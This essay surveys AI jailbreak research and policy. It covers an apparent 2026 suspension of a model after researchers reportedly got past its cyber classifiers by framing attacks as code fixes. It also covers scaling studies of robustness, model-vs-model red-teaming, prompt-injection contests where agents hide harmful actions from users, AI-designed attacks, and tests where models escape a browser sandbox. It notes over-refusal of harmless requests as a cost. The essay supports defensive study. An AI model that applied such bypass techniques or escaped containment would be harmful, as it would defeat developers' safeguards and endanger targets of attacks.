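### Comparing the answer with what is already available

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend judging a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people could do without it. In work with a larger group, they concluded that open models added little risk by automating the search for software flaws, but substantial risk by making it easier to produce intimate images of people without their consent.

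In the example, if each intruder could do £1,900 of the £2,000 damage with another tool, refusing prevents only £100 of damage each, or £1,000 in total. Preventing that much damage is a poor reason to turn away 990 owners, although they might be able to use the other tool too.

The problem with this reasoning is that every developer can use it. If five companies sell equally capable models, each can correctly say that its own refusal would change nothing, so all five answer. Every company then ends up with the standard of the least careful one. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* warns, however, that a careful company's safeguards achieve little if an attacker can take the same request to a competitor.

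The comparison also goes out of date. A flaw that only one model can find this year may be one that a free model can find next year, and then blocking the request no longer prevents much. Developers would have to keep checking what their competitors' models can do, which is easy for a list of known flaws but very hard for something like general help with biology.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

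Anthropic faced most of these problems at once with Fable 5, which it released in June 2026 and had to withdraw three days later. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos, which Anthropic had considered so dangerous that it gave only a handful of organisations access. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Fable 5 came out less than three months after that limited release. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with the less restricted Mythos 5, so it depended heavily on its guardrails.

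Anthropic divides computer-security requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break-ins that a client has authorised, writing exploits | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
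| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws | Allow, apart from mistakes |

For the high-risk category, Anthropic says the difference between legitimate and harmful work is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". This is almost exactly Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Anthropic's classifiers could not establish either, so Anthropic decided to refuse both kinds of work until it has a better way to limit access to trusted users.

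It also blocked many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier will often unlock only something harmless inside the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected this to frustrate users. Users were frustrated, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

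On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, one of Anthropic's major investors, told US officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, who had read the researchers' report. She said that the researchers had tested publicly known flaws and flaws they had put into code themselves, and that the report discussed no new flaws in real software. Anthropic said that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

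The researchers had reportedly presented the task as fixing code rather than attacking it, according to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*. If so, the classifier faced the problem of the 1,000 requests. An engineer has to find a program's flaws to repair it, and an intruder can ask for the same repair.

In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, an official said the administration spent hours early the next day, Friday, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the company got 90 minutes to do so but no details of the threat. At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter placing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which barred customers abroad and foreign nationals inside the United States from using them. Anthropic could not identify these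 users, and by about 10 p.m. everyone had lost access.

The people involved disagreed about what the Amazon report had shown. Administration officials treated it as a national security threat. One told Axios that they did not see other companies' models the same way because none had reached Mythos's level. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the government would never have stepped in if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

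Amazon did not publicly confirm that its researchers had tested the model. It said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

Anthropic said that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. It said weaker models could find the same flaws, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. It also said every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

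Moussouris thought the government had misread the research. She told the Washington Examiner that defenders need to use AI in exactly this way, and that nobody could stop the technique "without making the models less effective at finding bugs". She has relevant experience, having advised the government on export controls, though Anthropic gave her the report. Techzine also judged the jailbreak minor at most, but admitted that it knew few of the specifics. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk fields.

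Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. The Amazon researchers used known and planted flaws, many of which ordinary models can find. Their test therefore could not show whether the same prompts would have got Fable 5 to find flaws that no other model could, which was the ability the government was worried about. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes a test on harder flaws. Anthropic also reports that researchers from the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the safeguards before and after the repair and found them extraordinarily strong.

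The government had no agreed way to settle such a question. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, a Ukrainian article based on POLITICO's reporting, says both sides came to accept this during a series of emergency calls. Anthropic then sent a team of researchers to the Commerce Department in Washington to work on repairs and common rules.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. False positives during coding increased, as one would expect if the technique consisted of requests that honest programmers also make.

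The blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws. If Anthropic is right, the new classifier does very little to hinder an attacker who uses the Amazon technique on flaws like those in the report. It also inconveniences honest programmers less than a refusal would, since they still get an answer. The classifier makes more sense as a precaution against someone using the technique to find flaws that only Fable 5 could identify.

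### What became of the severity scale

After the suspension, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks in computer security, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on capability gain over existing tools, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. The sum gives a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, they rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

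Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that had let a model discover the flaw at that time would have rated highly because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. The Amazon technique would probably also rate zero, at least on the evidence in the report. Anthropic had argued for that conclusion in June and drafted the scale just after losing the argument, so it is reasonable to be wary of the scale. Still, a scale that ignored what attackers can already do would be hard to defend.

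The proposal has since become an industry project. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware found the framework strikingly similar to the proposal but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it. The Forum keeps the four factors under slightly different names and groups them into severity and likelihood. It treats capability gain as the most important factor, so a jailbreak that offers nothing new cannot rate highly on its other scores alone. Under the framework, developers should still deal with a jailbreak that scores zero through their ordinary policies and security ratings.

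The framework is still provisional, and the Forum plans to test it on different jailbreaks. It is also a voluntary standard from an association of AI companies, and nothing in the coverage by Tom's Hardware or Kumari suggests that the US government has agreed to use it. If another report like Amazon's arrived, officials could again decide for themselves how serious it was.

Even a finished scale would cover only part of the problem, because it rates ways of getting past safeguards. Jones and colleagues had Claude write sound code and a weaker model add the flaw, which required no jailbreak of Claude.

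## As models grow more capable, does attack or defence gain more?

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a strong model was useful to the attacker because it did its own, harmless part of the job well. Capability also affects how well a model's guardrails hold. A more capable model better understands what users intend and what its developer's rules mean, so it should recognise more harmful requests. But it also understands disguised requests that would have confused a weaker model. Attackers can also use capable models to write their attacks.

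More capable models should understand intent better, which should narrow the prevention gap. They should also be better at understanding disguised requests and at attacking other models, which should widen it. Only measurement can show which effects are larger, and researchers have mostly measured them on models well below today's best.

### Skills that refusal training never covered

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two explanations for why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions and continue text plausibly as well as to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can word a request so that these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. Refusal training uses far fewer examples than the main training, so it leaves many of the model's skills uncovered.

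In their clearest example, the researchers encoded 32 harmful requests in Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read them, and 91% of its replies were too confused to classify. GPT-4 could read them and gave a harmful answer to 34%. Each model answered only 3% of the same requests in plain English. The more capable model therefore had a vulnerability that the less capable one lacked.

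Other weaknesses shrank. Under a popular role-play jailbreak, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 97% of the requests and GPT-4 did so for 75%. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks tested worked on each model, including Claude.

Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models alone would not solve the problem. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it. They also expected the number of possible attacks to grow quickly as models learn new skills, because attackers can combine disguises. Ten disguises that work in any combination give 1,023 possibilities, and eleven give 2,047.

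In *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024), Cui, Xu and colleagues also described a gap between increasingly capable models and safety mechanisms that develop more slowly. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) revisited mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model can resist one at a time.

However, Wei and colleagues' prediction about growing models applies only if developers don't extend safety training to the new skills. Developers have extended it, at least to well-known disguises, which almost never worked against Claude Opus 4.8. They have also moved towards parity. Anthropic's classifiers are themselves language models, and its probe uses the activations of the model it guards. If that model has decoded a disguised request, its activations probably contain the meaning, so the probe doesn't have to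 decode it separately.

Greater capability could still help attackers. The disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tested made Claude Opus 4 much less accurate, which limits how much an attacker can get from them. A more capable model might lose much less accuracy, which would make the same disguises more useful to attackers even if they got past the guardrails no more often.

### When both sides double their computing

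*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025, first posted in 2024) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both get more computing power. Most of the experiments used language models turned into classifiers, because it is easy to tell whether a classifier has made a mistake.

The classifiers had six tasks. Four of the tasks were identifying spam, judging whether film reviews were positive, checking whether two passwords matched and comparing the lengths of two words. The other two used people's judgements of whether a chatbot's answers were helpful or harmless. A seventh experiment tested whether chat models refused harmful requests. The models came from the Pythia family, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 14 billion.

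The attacks were programs that searched for a short string of text to make the model give the wrong answer. Among models not trained against such attacks, larger ones were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, one Pythia model was easier to fool than another with about a fiftieth of its parameters. Size made no apparent difference when Pythia compared word lengths.

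Howe and colleagues then used adversarial training, repeatedly attacking the model and training it on the altered texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. More rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. To reach the same robustness, larger models needed fewer examples but more computing, because each example takes more computing to process.

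To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues fixed the attack success rate at 2%. They then calculated how much computing the attacker needed to reach that rate, *A*, for each amount the defender had spent on adversarial training, *D*. On a chart with logarithmic scales, the relationship was roughly a straight line, which corresponds to

*A* = *k* × *D*ˢ,

where *s* is the slope of the line and *k* sets its height. With a slope of 1, an attacker has to double their computing whenever the defender does. For every model size in the comparison, the slope was below 1, so the attacker could keep up by spending less than twice as much.

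Suppose the slope is 0.6 (an invented figure). If the developer doubles the computing used for adversarial training, the attacker needs only about 1.5 times as much computing as before (2^0.6) to keep the success rate at 2%. If the developer uses a thousand times as much, the attacker needs about 63 times as much. An attacker whose computing has also grown a thousandfold then has about 16 times what they need, so they can raise the success rate above 2%. To make the attacker need a thousand times as much, the developer would have to use 100,000 times as much.

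This calculation assumes that the developer keeps the same model size. Howe and colleagues found that with larger models, the same amount of computing for training forced the attacker to use more computing. If the developer in the example also switches to a larger model for which *k* is 20 times higher, the attacker needs about 1,260 times the original computing, so a thousandfold increase is no longer enough. Howe and colleagues therefore think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues, although attackers had it at every model size they studied.

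The trend may not extend to the leading commercial models, which are almost certainly much larger than the largest model in the comparison, at 11.6 billion parameters. Part of the attacker's extra cost also comes from running a larger model on every attempt, which someone with a flat-rate subscription might not pay. On the other hand, the main attack used information from inside the model, which outsiders don't have when they attack a hosted one. Howe and colleagues also point out that more efficient adversarial training, or several defences together, might change the slope.

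The comparison is also less favourable to defenders when the attack is unfamiliar. Among models trained to resist attack strings at the end of a text, larger ones were better than smaller ones at resisting strings placed slightly earlier, but none reliably resisted strings at the beginning. Greater size helped models generalise only to attacks quite similar to those they had seen.

### When the attacker is another model

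Howe and colleagues varied the attacker's computing power but not its intelligence. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) compared the results of more than 600 pairings in which one language model attacked another. The 22 attackers were open-weight models retrained not to refuse to help. The 29 targets included models from the same model families as the attackers and commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

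Each attacker tried to get answers to 50 harmful requests, using four published methods that imitate human attackers. Panfilov and colleagues counted an attack on a request as successful if at least one of up to 25 attempts worked, and used the best of the four methods for each pair of attacker and target. They measured capability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

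More capable models were better attackers, and their average success rate rose almost linearly with their test scores. More capable targets were harder to jailbreak. As the target improved, the success rate fell gradually while the target was weaker than the attacker, then quickly once it was more capable.

Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve to these results. They converted each test score *x*, as a fraction of 1, to log(*x* / (1 − *x*)), and subtracted the target's converted score from the attacker's to get a difference δ. For the median target, the predicted success rate is

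1 / (1 + *e*^−(1.73δ − 0.79)).

The following table applies this formula to a target that scores 80%, with attackers of different ability.

| Attacker's test score | δ | Predicted success within 25 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 62% | −0.90 | 9% |
| 70% | −0.54 | 15% |
| 80% | 0 | 31% |
| 85% | 0.35 | 45% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 65% |

No attacker in the study scored much above 62%, so the later rows depend on the assumption that the difference between the two models matters more than their absolute ability. If this is right, a new leading model is safest on the day of its release, when attackers have only weaker models to use against it. In the table, the predicted success rate against the same target rises from 9% to 65% as attackers get better models. A safety test from release day would then greatly understate the risk a year or two later. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that companies retest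 their existing systems whenever someone releases a substantially stronger open-weight model.

The same reasoning applies to comparisons of successive models, such as Franco's. Researchers need to test each model with the same attacker to compare them fairly, but they need the best attacker now available to estimate today's risk.

A developer can also delay the decline in robustness by putting more effort into safety, though this may make the model less useful to ordinary users. Four early models in Meta's Llama series were much more robust than their test scores would predict, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to intensive safety training. They note that the Llama 2 models were also known to refuse harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the same curve as most others.

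More capable targets are usually newer models, whose developers have often had more time to learn about jailbreaks and train against them. The fall in attack success may therefore partly reflect better safety training rather than greater intelligence. The evidence about attackers is cleaner, since every attacker had the same retraining and faced the same kinds of target. Attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores in social sciences such as psychology than with their scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasiveness may explain this, but acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove it.

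Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models surpass human ability. Their formula fixes human ability at a score of 89.8%, but in practice people learn from each other's discoveries and can use AI themselves. They acknowledge that their four methods do not include everything people do, and that a weaker model specially trained as an attacker might do better than expected from its test score.

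### Contests with human attackers

Large public contests against AI agents can help check this forecast, because the human attackers can change methods as they go. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents using 22 models to break their rules in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded.

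The more capable models tended to be somewhat more robust, but there were many exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but was not proportionally more robust. The UK AI Security Institute found that capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in robustness, but this finding may come from the same contest, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

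A later contest had a similar result. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The attackers had to use prompt injection to make the agent take a harmful action and, usually, to keep it from revealing this in its answer to the user. They succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

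Dziemian and colleagues compared these rates with the models' scores on a test of graduate-level science questions. Attacks succeeded slightly less often against more capable models (a correlation of −0.31), but the relationship was not statistically significant. With only 13 models, the data fit a true correlation anywhere from about −0.74 to 0.29, so we can't rule out that capability helps considerably. But capability clearly isn't the only factor, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on the science test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

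Among models from the same company, the more capable one was often more robust. This was true of the three Claude models and of two Amazon models. Models from one company are likely to have similar safety training, so these comparisons remove some of the differences between developers. But a company may also put more work into protecting its best model, which could explain some of that model's robustness.

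These weak correlations seem to conflict with the steep curve that Panfilov and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Panfilov and colleagues included models with as few as a billion parameters, whereas the contests mostly compared strong models with each other, and a relationship can be hard to detect within such a narrow range of ability. Another likely reason is that the second contest tested only prompt injection. An agent that understands what a harmful request means may still be unable to tell whether an instruction came from its user. The contests also measured the success rate across all attempts, rather than whether any of 25 attempts succeeded.

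A third reason is that human attackers can find methods that work on many models. In the later contest, Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on others. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. No attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much less robust model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Better models evidently stop many simple attacks, but the attacks that get through seem to exploit something the models have in common. Even for the most robust models, the number of successful attacks kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

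Gray Swan now repeats the prompt injection contest regularly, and had held further rounds through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. The organisers planned new scenarios for each round, so a lower attack success rate in a later round would not by itself show that models had improved.

New capabilities, such as tool use, also change what attackers can target. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites research in which turning a model into a coding agent raised the attack success rate by an average of 1.6 times. The underlying model was the same, so its refusal training apparently did not carry over fully from chat to work with code and files.

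### Longer reasoning as a defence

Some models reason before they answer, and developers can make them use more computing to do so. Varying the amount of reasoning is the most direct test of whether better reasoning improves safety, because the model itself stays the same.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning made two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more resistant to attack. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained hidden instructions. In many of the tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, although the researchers had not trained them against these attacks.

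The benefit was much less reliable when attackers asked for help with something harmful. Some attacks kept working however long the model reasoned, because attackers found versions of a request that the model could answer without clearly breaking the rules. Even human reviewers often disagreed about such cases. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more accurately with extra time but may still be unable to settle what a vague law means. Extra reasoning also can't supply missing facts, such as whether the person asking about a program's flaws owns the program.

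In a few cases, a little more reasoning initially made attacks *more* successful. Zaremba and colleagues think the models needed a minimum amount of computation to follow the attacker's instructions. This resembles GPT-4's weakness to encoded requests, but here the extra ability came from longer reasoning rather than a new model.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models, varying the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With the higher limit, one model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 75% of injected instructions, up from about 35%. It also became better at not revealing secret information in its instructions. But more reasoning made little difference to whether models refused harmful requests, as Zaremba and colleagues also found.

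Wu and colleagues then examined what happens if attackers can read a model's reasoning. A secret may appear there even when the model correctly leaves it out of the answer. If each token of reasoning independently has a 0.01% chance of revealing something harmful, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% in 100 tokens and about 80% in 16,000. In the experiments, longer reasoning also raised the risk. For one model, the share of prompt injection tests in which the injected instruction did not influence the reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20%. This is serious if the reasoning contains a password, but may be harmless if the attacker needs the agent to act and it never does. Hiding the reasoning helps, though Wu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes extract it and that some models use tools while they are still reasoning.

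Reasoning helped less in the contests. In the spring 2025 contest, it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly more robust, and longer reasoning had a negligible effect on o3-mini. In the later contest, attacks that had already beaten at least one model succeeded against Kimi K2 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it. Attackers can also target the reasoning. Of the 27 attack strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified, text that imitated a model's own reasoning had the highest success rate, 4.3%, although most of the models in that contest had reasoning turned off.

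Part of the disagreement probably comes from how clear the rules were. Wu and colleagues explicitly told the models to ignore other instructions in the text, so the models only had to remember and apply that rule. Contest participants could look for situations in which the right action was less obvious. Another explanation, from *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), is that extra reasoning helps mainly when a model is already fairly robust. One model that handles images gained little from longer reasoning until the researchers trained its image-processing part to resist attacks, after which the same increase in reasoning helped significantly. Reasoning may therefore add to the benefit of good safety training but be unable to replace it.

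### AI that looks for weaknesses

In the study by Panfilov and colleagues, models wrote the attacks, but people designed the methods. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents can now improve the methods too. The researchers gave an agent, usually one based on Claude Opus 4.6, more than 30 published attack programs and their results. The agent then wrote a new program, tested it and studied the outcome, repeating this about a hundred times in each run.

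One target was an open-weight OpenAI model that serves as a safety filter. On 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that the agent had not used during development, the best existing program succeeded 48% of the time. The agent's best programs from two separate runs succeeded 75% and 80% of the time. Against a large Meta model trained specially to resist prompt injection, the agent's best program succeeded every time, even though the agent had developed it on unrelated models. The best existing program succeeded 82% of the time.

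The agents mostly combined and adjusted ideas that people had already published, and did much worse without the collection of earlier programs. The attacks also need access to the target's parameters, so they do not work directly against a hosted model. But developing them did not depend on one company's AI, since Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, was one of the two best agents in the study. As with the attackers that Panfilov and colleagues tested, improvements in general ability seem to produce better attacks without anyone intending them to.

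Developers can use the same tools. *Claudini* recommends automated research of this kind as the minimum test for any new defence, instead of fixed lists of old attacks. Developers also have some advantages over outsiders, because they can examine their model's parameters, try attacks without being banned and begin before the model is released. Howe and colleagues' adversarial training was already an automated cycle of finding and repairing weaknesses, and Anthropic uses AI-generated attacks to train its classifiers.

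But repair is harder to automate than discovery. An agent can easily check whether an attack works. To check a repair, it must confirm that the repair also stops variations of the attack and doesn't block too many harmless requests. Models that learned to resist attack strings at the end of a text still failed when the strings came at the beginning. When Anthropic repaired Fable 5, false positives increased.

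A simple model shows how thorough the developer's search would have to be. Suppose a system has 20 weaknesses. The developer has a 90% chance of finding and repairing each one, and an attacker then has a 90% chance of finding each one that remains. If these chances are independent, the attacker has about an 85% chance of finding at least one weakness. If the developer's chance of finding and repairing each weakness rises to 99%, the attacker's chance of finding at least one falls to about 17%.

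These figures assume that the two sides search independently. If both use the same tool, the attacker will mostly find weaknesses that the developer has already repaired, and will do worse than the figures indicate. An attacker with a newer tool may find weaknesses that the developer's tool consistently missed. To keep the advantage of searching first, a developer therefore has to repeat the search whenever better models become available, including for products already in use.

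## Does the reliability that safety requires rise faster than guardrails improve?

A developer who keeps searching for weaknesses with the newest tools can probably keep lowering the attack success rate. But the rate that safety requires depends on how many people attack and how much damage each successful attack does. If these grow fast enough, the prevention gap widens even as every guardrail improves.

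The expected harm from malicious users in a year is

*H* = *N* × σ × *L*,

where *N* is the number of malicious attempts, σ is the share of them that end in the harmful result, and *L* is the average loss from each success.

Amer and colleagues put the expected loss from a single use of the model at no less than α × σ × λ, where α is the chance that the use is malicious and λ is the minimum loss from a success. If people use the model *U* times a year, *N* is α*U* on average, so the yearly harm is at least *N* × σ × λ.

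The bound applies even to simple policies that a program could enforce exactly, if the guardrail in use enforces them imperfectly. But Amer and colleagues assume the three quantities rather than derive them, so someone still has to estimate each one.

### A better guardrail and a wider gap

The figures in this example are invented. Between the two years, the guardrail's failure rate falls tenfold, the number of attempts triples, and the loss from each successful attempt rises fivefold. The last two rows assume that a regulator tolerates £100,000 of harm a year.

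| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious attempts a year | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Success rate per attempt | 10% | 1% |
| Loss per success | £10,000 | £50,000 |
| Expected harm a year | £1.0 million | £1.5 million |
| Highest tolerable success rate | 1% | 0.067% |
| Actual rate divided by tolerable rate | 10 | 15 |

The guardrail now stops 99% of attempts instead of 90%, yet expected harm has grown by half. To keep harm constant, the share of attempts that succeed would have had to fall fifteenfold (3 × 5), from 10% to about 0.67%.

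If the regulator tolerates a total harm of *T*, the highest tolerable success rate is *T* / (*N* × *L*). The actual rate is *H* / *T* times the tolerable one, so if *T* stays the same, the gap grows by the same factor as the expected harm.

The result would have reversed if the loss per success had only doubled. Expected harm would have fallen to £600,000, and failures would have run at six times the tolerable rate instead of ten. The guardrail is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the guardrail's success rate alone whether the gap has widened.

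It also matters whether the limit applies to total harm or to harm per use. Suppose attempts tripled only because everyone's use of the model tripled. Expected harm per use then fell by half, although total harm rose by half. We often judge travel by deaths per mile, and a similar standard seems reasonable for small frauds. It seems much less reasonable for an engineered pandemic, because more ordinary use of the model doesn't make a pandemic any less harmful.

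The three factors also affect each other. A low success rate may discourage attackers, which reduces *N*, but a model that can do more damage is often more profitable to misuse, which attracts more of them. The formula is therefore more useful for working out what a set of assumptions implies than for predicting next year's harm.

### How the worst case grows with use

More use can expose failures that testing missed, even if the model and its guardrails stay the same. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but a popular model answers billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate from a small test how bad the worst query will be in a much larger set.

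Because a query that the model refuses today may work on another try, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each query produces the harmful result, which they call its elicitation probability. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that only one query in *n* reaches, which serves as the forecast for the worst of *n* queries. They found that for large *n*, roughly,

−log *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*^(−*k*),

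where *c* and *k* are constants that they estimate from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 0.01% (10⁻⁴) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1% (10⁻³) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. According to the formula, it shrinks by a quarter again with every further tenfold increase in queries.

| Queries | Forecast for the worst query |
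| --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

In this example, a developer who tests 1,000 queries will probably see no harmful answers. But if a million users each send one query, at least one of them will probably find a query that gets a harmful answer about once in twenty tries, and that person can repeat it.

Jones and colleagues tested the method with queries that sought instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing, they mostly measured how likely Claude models were to produce one specific harmful sentence. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

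The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, but they overestimated the risk more often than they underestimated it. They underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution. In a smaller experiment that checked complete answers for a telltale word, three-quarters of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

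These forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model, which could make the worst case much worse than forecast. They also tested forecasts over no more than a thousandfold increase in queries, far less than the increase from a typical test to a year of public use. A developer can still use the method to estimate how much of the risk comes from growth in traffic alone.

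### What attackers gain from a bypass

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the best public measurements of how quickly models are becoming more useful for cyberattacks. In December 2025, the UK government reported that the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. By April 2026, AISI's estimate had fallen to four months, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. AISI wrote in a later post that recent models had exceeded its previous trends.

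If task length doubles every eight months, the success rate would have to fall about 2.8-fold a year to keep expected harm constant, or eightfold a year if the doubling time is four months. This assumes that the number of attempts stays constant and that loss per success rises in proportion to task length, which is not itself a measure of loss.

That may be achievable. The time an expert needed to jailbreak a model rose fortyfold between systems released six months apart, while task length grew less than threefold in six months even at the faster rate. Guardrails would be well ahead if the two numbers were directly comparable, but the jailbreaks concerned biology and the tasks concerned hacking. A fortyfold rise in one expert's time also does not mean a fortyfold fall in successful attacks.

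Loss can also jump while task length grows smoothly. A model that completes nine tenths of a network intrusion may do little damage, while a slightly better model that finishes it may do the full damage. AISI saw such a jump with Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it spent five months building. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

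Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and cheaper attacks may also lead to more attempts.

In some ways, Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run company network. It had no human defenders, AISI had turned off some Windows protections, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves.

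AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the results are evidence about *L*, not σ. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that AISI tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests.

The evidence about the number of attempts is much weaker. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* describes criminals as adopting AI rapidly, and cites several cases from 2026 and the NCSC's judgement that widely available models will make it easier for more people to carry out attacks. This suggests that *N* is rising, but individual cases don't show how many attempts occur, and companies may have become better at finding and reporting misuse.

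### OpenAI's Critical designation

OpenAI rates how dangerous its models' abilities are, and GPT-6 Astra is the first it has rated Critical for cybersecurity. In OpenAI's tests, the model broke out of a web browser's protective barrier and ran commands on the computer itself. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain full control of it.

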